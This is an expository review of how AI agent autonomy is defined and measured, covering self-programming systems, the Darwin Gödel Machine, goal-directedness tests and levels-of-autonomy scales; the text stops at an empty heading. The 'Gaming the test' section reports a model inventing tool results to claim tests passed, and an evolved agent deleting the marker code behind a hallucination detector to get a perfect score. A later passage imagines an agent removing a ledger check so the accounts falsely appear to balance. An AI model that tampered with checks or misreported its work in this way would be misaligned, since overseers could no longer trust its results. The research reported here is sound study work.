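The journal editorial *Approaches and Assumptions of Self-Programming in Achieving Artificial General Intelligence* (Thórisson, Nivel and colleagues, 2012) gives a working definition of a self-programming system as one that takes a goal and a set of actions it can perform, and produces a program of those actions that it predicts will achieve the goal. Designers supply the principles for writing programs, and the system determines the details while running, based on its experience. The editorial distinguishes three levels.

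| Level | What the system can do | How the accounts agent might do it |
|---|---|---|
| One | Combine its existing actions into new programs | Writes an import routine from its tools for reading and sorting files |
| Two | Also create new basic actions | Adds a tool for reading scanned invoices |
| Three | Also change the principles by which it writes programs | Decides to test every new routine on last year's files, and rewrites its procedure accordingly |

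Each level makes the system more flexible, but also less stable and harder to analyse. The rewriting has to stop at some level, because a program the system doesn't change must guide the rest. Thórisson and colleagues also warn that a self-programming system has more ways to go wrong than an ordinary one, and may reach its goal more slowly without good guiding principles.

The definition excludes learning that only adjusts the parameters of an existing program, which seems to rule out most updates to a language model's weights. It also excludes software that translates a complete specification into code. But it counts a plan as a program, so it includes systems that search for a sequence of actions leading to a goal. The replanning agent might therefore qualify in March even though it remembers nothing in April, which makes the definition a poor test of whether a system learns.

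Goertzel, in *Self-Programming = Learning about Intelligence-Critical System Features*, found it hard to separate self-programming from learning at all. Suppose two systems run the same ten thinking processes. In one, the processes are part of the fixed infrastructure, and in the other they are content that the system has stored. An identical improvement to one of them would count as self-programming in the first system and as ordinary learning in the second. Goertzel's solution is to ask how much the changed feature matters:

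self-programming = amount learned about a feature × how critical the feature is to the system's intelligence

A feature is critical to the extent that changes in it help predict changes in the system's intelligence. Suppose the amount learned and the criticality are each scored from 0 to 1, then multiplied. If the accounts agent completely learns (1) a supplier's new address, which has a criticality of 0.01, the result is 0.01. If it learns a modest amount (0.3) about how to check its own work, which has a criticality of 0.8, the result is 0.24.

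The two definitions can classify the same change differently. A new import routine for one bank is self-programming under the editorial's definition but scores very low on Goertzel's measure. Conversely, the editorial's definition excludes a weight update that improves the agent's reasoning, which would score highly on Goertzel's measure. Goertzel's distinction is more relevant for deciding which changes need careful review, and he suggests that a system should be especially cautious with critical features and back itself up before altering them. However, his measure requires a way to score the system's intelligence, and the formal definition he uses isn't a practical test. He ends his paper unsure whether self-programming is an important idea for AI.

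### Scoring architectures for autonomy

Thórisson and Helgason (2012), in *Cognitive Architectures and Autonomy*, compared nine cognitive architectures, which are software frameworks that combine abilities such as memory, reasoning and learning. They gave each up to five points for operating in real time, managing limited resources, learning, and meta-learning. They use "meta-learning" to mean a system's ability to improve how it learns and how it controls its own workings, which includes rewriting its own structure.

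Ikon Flux scored highest, with 17 out of 20. CLARION, LIDA and NARS scored 15 each, OSCAR 9, Ymir 8, Soar and AKIRA 7 each, and ACT-R 6. According to the review, Soar and ACT-R do not account for the passage of time, so either could still be working on a problem after the moment to act had passed.

The ranking is weak evidence that self-programming makes a system more autonomous. One of the reviewers, Thórisson, had co-written the 2009 paper on Ikon Flux, and the scores were the reviewers' own estimates of each architecture's potential. Their rules required strong demonstrated results for full marks, but Ikon Flux had not yet demonstrated learning or meta-learning, and they marked its total as only indicative. They also acknowledged that "autonomy can be envisioned without meta-learning", which is hard to reconcile with defining autonomy as self-programming.

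*Cognitive Architectures and Autonomy* is a set of replies edited by Duch, Tan and Franklin (2012). In it, Pei Wang, who developed NARS, raised the same difficulty as Goertzel. Changing a rule of inference is meta-learning in a system that stores the rule as code but only learning in a system that stores it as a statement, so it would be unfair to call the first system more autonomous. Wang added that every system needs an "invariant core". Thórisson and Helgason agreed that some low-level principles must stay fixed if people want the system to be predictable.

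Ryan McCall and Stan Franklin asked whether anyone had demonstrated that an agent performed better by changing its own workings in real time. They worried that such an agent might disable itself, and thought human researchers would remain better at designing AI architectures for the foreseeable future. Thórisson and Helgason replied that forthcoming results from AERA, an architecture based partly on Ikon Flux, would show an agent changing its structure while running, after first simulating the effects. They also argued that a system with human-level intelligence would be too complex for people to build by hand, which is a reason to want self-programming but not the demonstration McCall and Franklin had asked for.

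Castelfranchi, who had distinguished executive from goal autonomy, objected that autonomy is a relation, in which an agent is autonomous from someone with respect to something. Loki, for example, was autonomous from its programmers in its reactions on stage, but not in its drives. Thórisson and Helgason considered such distinctions excessive for the architectures of the time. The distinctions are useful for describing later systems, in which agents can rewrite some parts while people keep control of others.

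### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Language models removed one obstacle that had led Nivel and Thórisson to invent their own language, because they can read and write ordinary code. An agent's scaffold is ordinary code, so an agent can edit it. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, built a system that does this repeatedly and replaces the Gödel machine's proofs with tests. It starts with one simple coding agent and keeps an archive of its descendants. Each round has five steps:

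1. The system picks a parent from the archive.
2. A separate language model reads the record of a task the parent failed and proposes one general improvement.
3. The parent edits its own code to make that improvement, which creates a child.
4. The child attempts 10 programming tasks, then 50 more if it can still edit code. The most promising agents attempt up to 200.
5. The system keeps the child if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scored worse than its parent, and discards it otherwise.

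Keeping poor performers lets the system return to ideas that pay off later. It chooses parents at random, with weights that favour agents that score well and have few children. If *a* is the share of tasks an agent solves and *n* is its number of working children, then

weight = 1/(1 + *e*^(−10(*a* − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + *n*)

An agent that solves half its tasks and has four children has a weight of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10. An agent that solves 40% of its tasks and has no children has a weight of 0.27, so the system is nearly three times as likely to choose it.

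Zhang and colleagues ran 80 rounds on SWE-bench, a set of real problems in Python software, and 80 on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages.

| Test | Starting agent | Best descendant |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, tasks used in the search | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| Polyglot, tasks used in the search | 14.0% | 38.0% |
| Polyglot, whole benchmark | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| Polyglot, agent developed on SWE-bench | 14.2% | 28.9% |
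| SWE-bench, agent developed on Polyglot | 20.0% | 24.5% |

The gain on Polyglot shrinks from 24 points to 16.5 when the agent is tested on the whole benchmark. This is normal when the best of many agents is chosen by scores on a small set of tasks, since some of those scores are partly luck. Results on a benchmark not used in the search are better evidence of improvement. An agent developed on SWE-bench did almost as well on Polyglot as the agent developed there, so its changes must have been generally useful. The agent developed on Polyglot improved much less on SWE-bench.

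The changes were familiar programming features. The modified agents could view and edit part of a file instead of the whole file, retry when a solution was empty or changed only the tests, and generate several solutions and have a model pick the best. The best descendant scored about the same as the best open-source agent designed by people, which scored 51.0% on the same SWE-bench tasks. The models in these experiments are now old, and Zhang and colleagues note that stronger models do well on such benchmarks with simpler scaffolds.

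They also answered McCall and Franklin's question, at least for coding. In a control run, the original agent wrote every modification, so improved agents never improved others. The control's progress slowed after the early rounds, and the full system did better. The full run on SWE-bench took about two weeks and cost about $22,000, while the control cost about $10,000.

### Gaming the test

In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues used the system to fix a fault in Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When its context became very long, the model sometimes wrote a tool call and an invented result as plain text. For example, it would report that all tests had passed when it had run none. To detect this, the researchers' software added special markers whenever the agent actually used a tool. If those markers also appeared in the model's own text, the model was imitating tool use. Agents could score up to 2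 points for using tools without inventing calls or results.

One agent reached 1.67 by making real improvements, such as filtering invented tool calls out of its output. Another got a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications in its line of descent. It had been told to leave the markers alone but removed the code that added them, so the detector missed the fault, which was still there. The researchers had hidden the scoring code from the agents, and found that this kind of gaming was more common when they didn't hide it.

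A similar risk existed in the main experiment. The model that proposed improvements could see the hidden tests for the failed task, so an agent might have been given code that just produced the right answers. Zhang and colleagues checked the logs and modifications and found no sign of this. The gains on the other benchmark also make it unlikely that this explains most of the improvement.

### Rewriting the improver

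In the Darwin Gödel Machine, people wrote the procedure that turns a failure into a proposed improvement, and the agents couldn't change it. That limit matters less in coding than in a task like writing poetry, because an agent that gets better at coding also gets better at editing itself.

In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) therefore put the part that does the task and the part that makes improvements into one program that the agent can edit. This system matched the Darwin Gödel Machine's gains in coding and did significantly better at reviewing papers and designing rewards for robots. Agents added a lasting memory and a record of which changes had worked. When the researchers moved agents from paper review and robot reward design to grading Olympiad mathematics, nearly all the benefit came from the improved version of the part that makes improvements. This is close to the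 editorial's third level, because the agents changed how they wrote later programs.

*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes two other successors that change different parts of the loop. The Huxley-Gödel Machine guides its search by the productivity of an agent's whole line of descendants, and Live-SWE-Agent rewrites its tools while working on a software problem. Live-SWE-Agent is more relevant to adaptation in a job than the Darwin Gödel Machine, which does all its rewriting before anyone puts the resulting agent to work. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), agents in several earlier systems, including Voyager, wrote new programs but did not rewrite the mechanism they used to improve.

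In the main hyperagent experiments, people still fixed the language model, the tasks, the scoring and the method of choosing parents. Zhang and colleagues say their results do not show that improvement speeds itself up or continues without limit. In the earlier paper on the Darwin Gödel Machine, Zhang and colleagues also considered agents that would rewrite the scripts used to train their own language model, but left this for later work because training takes so much computing power.

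### Autonomy with a fixed evaluator

Under the two-part definition of autonomy, people set the top-level goal, and a fixed evaluator is one way to do so. A system can therefore program itself even if people decide what counts as an improvement. This would be much harder to defend if autonomy meant setting one's own ultimate goals. People might also want to protect the evaluator from the system. The agent that removed the markers found a new way to raise its score, but the score no longer measured what the researchers wanted.

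A more serious problem is deciding which system has adapted. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, agents write the changes, but a loop written by people chooses which agents to modify and stores the new versions. The agents and the loop together adapt through experience. If a company bought the best agent without the loop, it would have a program that stays the same until somebody edits it. That agent would be no more autonomous than an identical program written by a person. The rise from 20% to 50% therefore does not show that the agent will improve at the company's own work.

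A system can also adapt without rewriting any code. If the bank moves its columns, the accounts agent can write a note about the new layout or rewrite its import routine, and either change could prevent the same problem in April. The rewritten routine may run faster and cost less, since the model doesn't have to interpret a note each month, but a note is easier for a bookkeeper to check. Neither advantage makes the agent more autonomous, so self-programming is better treated as one means of adaptation than as the definition of autonomy.

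To measure what the rewriting contributes, a company could extend the erased-memory control. Suppose the full agent completes 64% of difficult cases in June, a copy with its original code and all its notes completes 58%, and a copy with its original code and no notes completes 44%. The rewritten code would account for 6 of the 20 percentage points gained through experience. Testers would need to check that the original code could still use the notes, because otherwise the copy with notes might fail for that reason alone.

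The company would also have to decide which code the agent may change. Letting it rewrite the import routine is fairly safe if a separate program compares the ledger with the bank balance afterwards. If the agent can rewrite that program too, it could remove the comparison and make the accounts appear to balance every month, even when they don't.

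## Telling the system's own choices from its designers' and users'

The two-part definition requires a system to choose its own subgoals, but behaviour often doesn't show who chose them. Suppose that in March the accounts agent emails the supplier to ask for the missing invoice. The idea could have come from any of these places:

- The user: the finance director's request ended with "chase anything that's missing".
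- The prompt: the vendor's standing instructions tell the model to contact the supplier whenever a document is missing.
- The scaffold's code: a routine finds unmatched payments and creates an email task for each one.
- Training: the model's developers rewarded it for contacting suppliers in thousands of similar cases, so it now does this almost regardless of circumstances.
- The model's reasoning about this payment: it worked out that the supplier would have a copy.

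The supplier receives the same email wherever the subgoal came from, so a test that only looks for the email gives every case the same score. If the user, the prompt or the code supplied the subgoal, the model didn't choose it. Training is harder to separate from reasoning, because the model's ability to reason also came from training. Researchers have approached the problem with formulas that measure how far a system determines its own behaviour, and with experiments that remove one possible source at a time.

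### How far a system determines its own states

*Autonomy: an information theoretic perspective* (Bertschinger, Olbrich and colleagues, 2008) proposed measuring autonomy by how much a system's present state helps predict its next one when we already know what the environment has been doing.

autonomy = *H*(next state | environment) − *H*(next state | environment, present state)

*H* is entropy, the uncertainty that remains once the values after the bar are known. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and a certain outcome has an entropy of 0. The formula removes the uncertainty that outside influences explain, then measures how much of the rest the system's own state explains. Plasticity instead measures how much outside observations influence an agent's actions.

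Four lamps show what the formula does. Each is on or off, and may change once a second.

| Lamp | Uncertainty, knowing the environment | Uncertainty, also knowing the lamp's present state | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies a neighbouring lamp one second later | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Goes on or off at random, like a fair coin | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Toggles itself every second, from a random start | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |
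| Toggles when a passer-by presses a button, which happens at random half the time | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |

The copying lamp scores zero because its neighbour determines everything it does. The coin-like lamp is free of outside influence, but it also scores zero because its past has no effect on its future, so the formula rightly distinguishes autonomy from randomness. The self-toggling lamp scores a full bit. Its random start matters because, if it always started on, anyone counting the seconds would know its next state without looking at it.

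The self-toggling lamp does not choose goals. An electrician wired it to toggle, and the formula leaves out the electrician's contribution because it ended before the measurement began. A language model's training also ends before the agent sees a bank statement, so the formula leaves that out too. The measure can also give a low score to an agent that chooses well. An accounts agent that starts afresh each month and always picks the best subgoal for its documents scores zero, because the documents determine its choice.

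The button-operated lamp scores as high as the self-toggling one, even though the passer-by decides when it changes. Predicting its next state requires both its present state and the button press, because neither helps alone. *The Information Theory of Individuality* (2014) discusses this case, which logicians call XOR. If we ignored the button and measured only how well the lamp's present state predicts its next one, the score would fall from 1 bit to 0. Bertschinger and colleagues acknowledge that in such cases we can't attribute the result to the system or the environment alone.

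Bertschinger and colleagues recommend ignoring the environment when the system fully controls it, and using the formula above when the system has no influence on it. Most agents influence their environment without fully controlling it. The accounts agent's emails change the mailbox that it reads the next day, so a pattern in its behaviour may originate in the agent or in the mailbox. They therefore also define a causal version of the measure for systems whose internal connections the tester knows. *Quantifying the Autonomy of Structurally Diverse Automata* (Albantakis, 2021) explains that causal measures have an advantage because a tester can put a system into states that it might never reach by itself. Scores based only on observation also depend on the tasks the agent was doing at the time.

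Seth (2010), in *Measuring autonomy and emergence via Granger causality*, applies the same idea to prediction errors. The tester predicts the system's behaviour twice, first from the environment's past alone and then from the environment's past and the system's own. For a single measured quantity,

autonomy = ln(variance of errors without the system's past ÷ variance of errors with it)

Suppose the tester predicts how many emails the accounts agent will send each day. If the predictions have an error variance of 4 when they use only the incoming payments, and 1 when the tester adds the agent's earlier behaviour, the score is ln(4/1), or about 1.39. If adding the earlier behaviour doesn't reduce the error variance, the score is ln 1 = 0. Seth tried the measure on a simulation of predation, in which evolutionary adaptation increased autonomy.

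The two measures are closely related: *Reconciling emergences* (2020) restates Seth's condition for autonomy as the information-theoretic measure being above zero. But Seth's method usually fits linear relationships, so it would give the button-operated lamp a score of zero, because neither the lamp's state nor the button press is linearly related to what the lamp does next. For the self-toggling lamp, the second prediction is perfect, so the score is infinite.

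### Where to draw the boundary

Both formulas require the tester to decide beforehand what belongs to the system, and that decision can greatly affect the result. Barrett, Barnett and Seth (2010) show this in *Multivariate Granger Causality and Generalized Variance*. If a component that is autonomous from its surroundings gets an exact duplicate, it no longer appears autonomous, though the pair together still is, because the duplicate's past predicts the component's behaviour as well as its own past does.

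An accounts agent that logs every decision creates something like a duplicate of its memory. If the tester treats the log as part of the environment, the agent's memory adds no information beyond the log, and its score falls to zero. The score would recover if the agent stopped keeping the log, or if the tester counted the log as part of the system.

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that this problem is general. They define agency as a system's capacity to steer outcomes towards a goal, and adopt an account with four conditions. Each one depends on a choice by the observer:

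- Boundary. The physicist Niels Bohr gave the example of a person holding a stick, which we may treat as part of the person or as part of the surroundings.
- Source of action. A wall that a wrecking ball knocks over isn't the source of its own movement. In harder cases, the answer depends on which variables the analyst puts in the causal model, and two reasonable sets can disagree about whether there is an agent at all.
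- Goal. We can describe a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20° as having that temperature as its goal. To exclude such descriptions, we need a further rule about which goals count.
- Adaptation. A fixed rule that responds differently to different inputs is adaptive if any change in output counts, but not if only a change in the rule counts.

Abel and colleagues call a set of these choices a reference frame. Their argument is philosophical, and they leave a formal proof and a method for selecting frames to later work. They also call the choices arbitrary, which seems too strong, because the purpose of a measurement often determines them. Suppose the vendor's prompt for the accounts agent includes an instruction to contact suppliers, but the company that bought the agent never mentioned contacting them.

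| Who is asking | What they count as the system | Did the system choose to email the supplier? |
|---|---|---|
| A developer comparing models | The model | No, the instruction came from outside |
| The company that bought the agent | The model and the scaffold | Yes, in the sense that the company didn't ask for it |
| A researcher studying self-improvement | The model, the scaffold and the loop that rewrites the scaffold | Only if the loop, and not a person, wrote the instruction |

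These answers don't conflict, because each draws the system's boundary in a different place. Similarly, a passenger has one speed relative to the train and another relative to the platform, and neither is a matter of opinion. A tester who publishes an autonomy score should therefore state where they drew the boundary and what they counted as a goal and as adaptation. Otherwise, a buyer can't compare vendors' scores, because one vendor may have measured a model and another a complete product.

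### Measures of goal-directedness

Another group of measures tests whether a system behaves as if it were pursuing a particular goal. Any behaviour fits some goal, such as the goal of doing exactly what the system did. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) addresses this problem by letting testers define goals over outcomes, such as whether a ledger balances, instead of over the system's own actions. Its measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness, depends on how well testers can predict a system's behaviour by assuming that it pursues a goal. The score is zero for outcomes the system cannot influence. In *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, Xu and Rivera (2024) propose a measure intended to be easier to compute. It checks whether a system's behaviour is close to the best possible for many goals that offer rewards in only a few situations. Both measures have had only small-scale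 tests.

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tested language models directly. A model that fails may lack ability rather than commitment to the goal, so they compare its result with the best its abilities would allow:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) ÷ (best result its abilities allow − random result)

In one task, a model has to choose two blocks that make the tallest possible tower. It can measure each block as often as it likes, but the measurements are noisy. Everitt and colleagues test the model's measuring separately and use its errors to estimate how tall a tower it could build. Suppose a random pair of blocks averages 15 cm and the model's measuring skill would allow 18 cm. If it builds a tower of 16.5 cm, its goal-directedness is (16.5 − 15) ÷ (18 − 15) = 0.5. A model that measures badly can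 still score 1 if it builds as tall a tower as its measuring skill allows.

Most of the models, which date from 2025 or earlier, fell short of full goal-directedness. All of them took fewer measurements when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, then measured each one once. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its results, but they stayed well below what its abilities allowed. The models ranked in roughly the same order on different tasks, which suggests the goal-directedness score reflects something fairly stable about a model.

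The score covers only the goal in the prompt. Everitt and colleagues point out that training may have given models other aims, such as finishing quickly, which could conflict with careful measurement. A low score might mean that the model is pursuing its developers' goal instead of the user's. A high score doesn't show who chose the steps, since an agent can use its full ability to follow steps someone else chose.

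Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, came closer to testing the choice of subgoals. They had a small model, GPT-OSS-20B, move through a grid to a target square. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the target every time, as if it understood that it needed the key. When they removed the door, it still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wasted moves were towards the key. In another grid, two equally short routes led to the target, and one had a useless key on it. The model picked up that key 67.3% of the time and reached the target less often than in the same grid without a key (71.4% against 75.5%).

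The model's perfect record with the locked door therefore isn't good evidence that it fetched the key only because it needed it. Its tendency to fetch keys might come from the prompt, which explained what keys and doors do, or from training text in which keys are usually worth having. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these sources, but it does show that the model still pursued the key to some extent when the key had no use.

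Arghal and colleagues also used probes, small programs trained to read information from a model's internal activity. The probes recovered a rough map of the grid and plans several moves long. This is evidence that the model represents a plan, but it doesn't show where the plan came from. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that neither behaviour nor internal states can be used to measure goal-directedness objectively. Even if they are right, a tester can still check whether removing a particular sentence from the prompt makes a subgoal disappear.

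### Supplying the plan, swapping the scaffold, swapping the model

Suppose a company tests two models on 100 payments with missing invoices. Only one of the two prompt versions mentions writing to suppliers. The table gives the share of cases in which the agent writes to the supplier.

| | Prompt without the suggestion | Prompt with the suggestion | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 10% | 80% | 70 points |
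| Model B | 75% | 85% | 10 points |

Model A adopts the subgoal mostly because the prompt suggests it, whereas model B usually adopts it without the suggestion. The average effect of the suggestion, 40 points, describes neither model. If the company had tested only model A with the suggestion and model B without it, it would have seen rates of 80% and 75% and concluded that the two models were much alike.

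Model B might still be repeating something from its training. The company could check by giving it cases in which the supplier has gone out of business. If it kept emailing the supplier, those emails would resemble GPT-OSS-20B's useless keys.

Zhang, Xu and Chen (2026), in *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?*, ran an experiment of this kind on simulated customer service for a shop. Some agents received a plan written in advance for their task. Others received a sham plan with the same number of words, made of shuffled text from the shop's policies, to control for the possibility that any extra text changes an agent's behaviour. Agents with a real plan succeeded 7.17 percentage points more often (90% confidence interval, 1.15 to 13.36), mostly because they did better on complex tasks.

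The gain suggests that these agents didn't always find good subgoals by themselves. DeepSeek Flash and Qwen gained most, while Kimi gained almost nothing despite starting from a similar success rate. A gain near zero is hard to interpret, because the model may already find the right steps or may be unable to follow the ones it receives.

The same study shows that a scaffold can improve an agent's record without changing any of its subgoals. Zhang and colleagues added a checker that reviewed each task after the agent had finished and had already issued any mistaken refunds. With the checker, the share of runs that ended in a wrong result but passed as complete fell from 57% to 21%.

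Testers can also vary how much of the idea they supply. Zhao, Magka and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark*, used a competition to train a small language model as fast as possible. An agent starts with the code behind one record and tries to match the next. It may receive no hint, or a description of the human improvement as pseudocode, as ordinary text or as a short paper. Its score is the share of the speed-up it recovers:

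score = (old record − agent's time) ÷ (old record − new record)

If the old record is 200 seconds and the new one is 180, an agent that takes 190 scores 0.5. With a hint, the agent only has to carry out a person's idea instead of deciding for itself what to try. Zhao and colleagues combined the hints with five search scaffolds and four models, all now old. Even with detailed hints, the agents struggled to match the next record, so a lack of ideas can't have been their only problem.

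Using a different scaffold with the same model can change the results considerably. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), GPT-4o completed 10 of 15 customer service tasks in one scaffold and 6 in another. Scaffolds with equal scores can also succeed on different tasks. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 82.1% in two scaffolds on a test of reproducing published research, but the outcomes differed on 12 of the 39 tasks. In *ReCreate* (2026), one model was tested in five scaffolds. It solved 147 software problems in the best scaffold, 184 in at least one and only 52 in all five. Some of these differences are probably due to chance, since the same model and scaffold may solve different problems from one run to the next. Testers would need to run each combination several times to separate chance from the scaffold's effect.

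Public leaderboards rarely allow such comparisons. Bulut (2026), in *Model or Scaffold?*, analysed 166 runs on SWE-bench Verified, a checked set of 500 of the benchmark's software problems. Of the 111 models, 93 appeared in only one scaffold. Bulut treats an agent's ability as a sum:

ability = model's contribution + scaffold's contribution + contribution of the particular pair

The contribution of each model-scaffold pair includes random variation and the effect of a scaffold suiting one model better than another. Bulut then calculated how much of the variation in ability came from each part.

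| Runs | Model | Scaffold | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, all runs | 53% | 38% | 9% |
| SWE-bench Verified, only models and scaffolds that overlap | 81% | 14% | 5% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0, another test of coding agents | 88% | 8% | 4% |

The figures for the overlapping runs are more trustworthy, because in most of the others the model's effect can't be separated from its scaffold's. But only 35 runs overlap, and the model's share could be anywhere from 54% to 93%. In some cases, the result also depends on which model is paired with which scaffold. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got its best result, 53%, with one company's scaffold, but GPT-4o scored only 26% with it, compared with 38% to 39% in two other scaffolds.

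These percentages describe differences between agents, not shares of the decisions within one agent. If every scaffold supplied the same plan, the scaffold's share would be zero, even if that plan set every subgoal. To find out where the subgoals came from, testers have to record which ones the agent pursues and see how they change when the scaffold is changed.

Assigning planning and execution to different models separates them further. *Does The Way You Plan Matter?* (2026) did this with agents that perform tasks on websites. GPT-4.1-mini was better at writing plans, while Gemini seemed better suited to carrying them out. This method works only if the executor follows the plan. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026), agents using a general-purpose scaffold followed the structure of their declared plan in only 22% to 45% of runs, so an agent's written plan is weak evidence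 of what guided its behaviour. Scaffolds built to enforce each type of plan raised success from 48% to 92% on a set of simulated household tasks.

### Asking a language model to grade autonomy

Having a language model rate an agent's autonomy from a transcript, as Anthropic does for its autonomy scores, is less expensive than running experiments like these. But the model's ratings can be consistent without being right. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026), a model judging customer service agents agreed with its own earlier verdicts 98.2% of the time, but with the benchmark's pass-or-fail scoring only 56.2% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from a coin toss.

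Graders also have biases that can affect autonomy scores. They tend to score output from their own model higher. *BabelJudge* (2026) adds that, when comparing agent transcripts, they may score the longer one higher whether or not the extra steps are useful. They can also fail to detect calls to tools that don't exist. A grader biased towards longer transcripts might give the accounts agent a higher autonomy score for emailing six unrelated suppliers than for opening the shared folder.

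Models give better answers to narrower questions. *iPrefBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate phones, compared a model's verdicts with people's on 100 transcripts. The model and the people agreed on 95.7% of individual criteria, and agreement remained high after correcting for chance. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026) asks a model which subgoal each step serves, whether that subgoal is feasible at that point and whether the step makes progress. Such answers are easier to compare with human labels than a general rating of autonomy is.

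Even a perfectly accurate grader could not tell where a subgoal came from if it saw only the agent's actions. Model A with the suggestion and model B without it may search the mailbox the same way and send the same email. The grader would also need the user's request, the vendor's prompt and the scaffold's code to check whether any of them mentions writing to suppliers. If none does, the subgoal came from the model, but the grader still couldn't tell whether the model reasoned its way to it or repeated what its training had rewarded. To find out, the tester would have to change the facts of the case and run the agent again.

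## Measuring how much human involvement a system needs or is given

A tester has to run an agent repeatedly with different prompts, scaffolds or facts to find out where a subgoal came from. Most published measures of autonomy instead grade independence from human intervention, which is easier to test. A low score is ambiguous, because the agent may need people's help or the company may require human involvement that the agent doesn't need.

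### Levels of automation

In 1978, engineers Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank described ten levels of automation in their study of remotely controlled undersea vehicles. At level 1, a person makes every decision without help. At level 4, the computer suggests one course of action. At level 5, it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6, it does so unless the person vetoes it within a limited time. At level 10, the computer decides everything and ignores the person. Pittman (2024), in *A Measure for Level of Autonomy Based on Observable System Behavior*, treats this work as the foundation of later ten-level scales.

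These levels can apply to one decision at a time, which suits an agent that people supervise more closely on some tasks than on others. The accounts agent might be at level 5 for emails to suppliers, which the finance director has to approve, and at level 7 for ledger entries, which it makes and then reports, so an average rating of level 6 would be wrong for both.

The Society of Automotive Engineers has a better-known scale for cars, from 0 to 5. At level 2, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver has to stay engaged. At level 3, it drives itself under certain conditions while the driver stays ready to take over. A level 4 car needs no driver under its specified conditions, and a level 5 car needs none anywhere. A level 5 car can therefore drive itself in more places than a level 4 car, but it needs no less human involvement on a trip that both could make.

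*Measuring AI agent autonomy* (Cihon, Stein and colleagues, 2025) compares the driving levels with those for medical robots, which depend partly on who chooses the plan. At level 3 of the medical scale, a person selects the plan and oversees the robot carrying it out. At level 4, the robot makes the decisions under human oversight.

Researchers at Google DeepMind led by Meredith Ringel Morris applied levels of this kind to general AI systems in 2023. They described the AI's role as a tool, consultant, collaborator, expert or agent, and treated autonomy as a deployment choice separate from capability. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) instead describes the user's role. Both scales include a "consultant", but in the 2023 scale this is the AI, which contributes when someone calls on it, while in the 2025 scale it is the user, and the agent runs the work.

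| Level | User's role | How the accounts agent would close March |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The bookkeeper decides each step and asks the agent to find an invoice or draft an email |
| 2 | Collaborator | The agent drafts a plan; the bookkeeper edits it, does some of the tasks and can take over any of the others |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and works, and asks for advice; the bookkeeper can request changes but not take over |
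| 4 | Approver | The agent works alone until it needs a password or approval for a payment |
| 5 | Observer | The agent does everything; the bookkeeper can read the log or switch it off |

The same model with the same tools could work at any of these levels, so Feng and colleagues call autonomy a design decision. A developer can require a very capable agent to consult its user before every action, or let a weak one run unsupervised on simple tasks.

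Between levels 1 and 3, responsibility for planning shifts from the user to the agent, so the lower part of the scale indicates who chooses the subgoals. From level 3 upwards, the agent makes the plan and the levels differ only in supervision. But a system can reach the top level without planning at all. Feng and colleagues give the example of an agent whose only tool is a calculator. If it processes sums in the background all day without supervision, it has high autonomy but little agency, by which they mean the capacity to form an intention and act on it. The fixed accounting script is a similar case.

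### Agentic profiles

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, measure an agent's independence separately from how it handles goals. *Nature* published their framework in August 2026 as *Agentic profiles for effective AI governance* (2026). An agentic profile has four dimensions. Autonomy is the capacity to act without external direction or control. Efficacy is how much the agent can change its environment, with physical environments given more weight than simulated ones. Goal complexity covers planning and subgoals, and generality is the range of tasks the agent can do.

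The autonomy scale adapts the levels of driving automation. At A.3, a system does most tasks independently but relies on a person for critical decisions. At A.4, it does every task alone in certain circumstances, and at A.5 it does so in all circumstances. On the goal complexity scale, a system at GC.2 pursues a single goal through a complex sequence of actions. At GC.3, it can break a goal into subgoals, and at GC.4 it can balance and order many difficult subgoals. At GC.5, it can also generate its own goal structures without limit.

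| System | Autonomy | Goal complexity | Efficacy | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go | A.3 | GC.2 | E.1 | G.1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | A.2 | GC.3 | E.2 | G.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | A.3 | GC.4 | E.3 | G.3 |
| Waymo's driverless car | A.4 | GC.4 | E.4 | G.2 |

AlphaGo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet have the same autonomy rating but are two levels apart on goal complexity. ChatGPT-3.5 rates lower than AlphaGo on autonomy but higher on goal complexity. If these ratings are right, a system's independence does not reliably indicate how well it handles subgoals.

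Kasirzadeh and Gabriel based the ratings on argument rather than testing, and some are debatable. AlphaGo chooses every move without help but gets only A.3 because people start and end its games, deal with technical faults and make sure it follows tournament rules. ChatGPT-3.5 gets GC.3, the level for breaking goals into subgoals, although Kasirzadeh and Gabriel note that it lacks the reasoning needed to do this for sufficiently complex requests. None of the four dimensions measures whether a system learns from its work.

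### One agent on two scales

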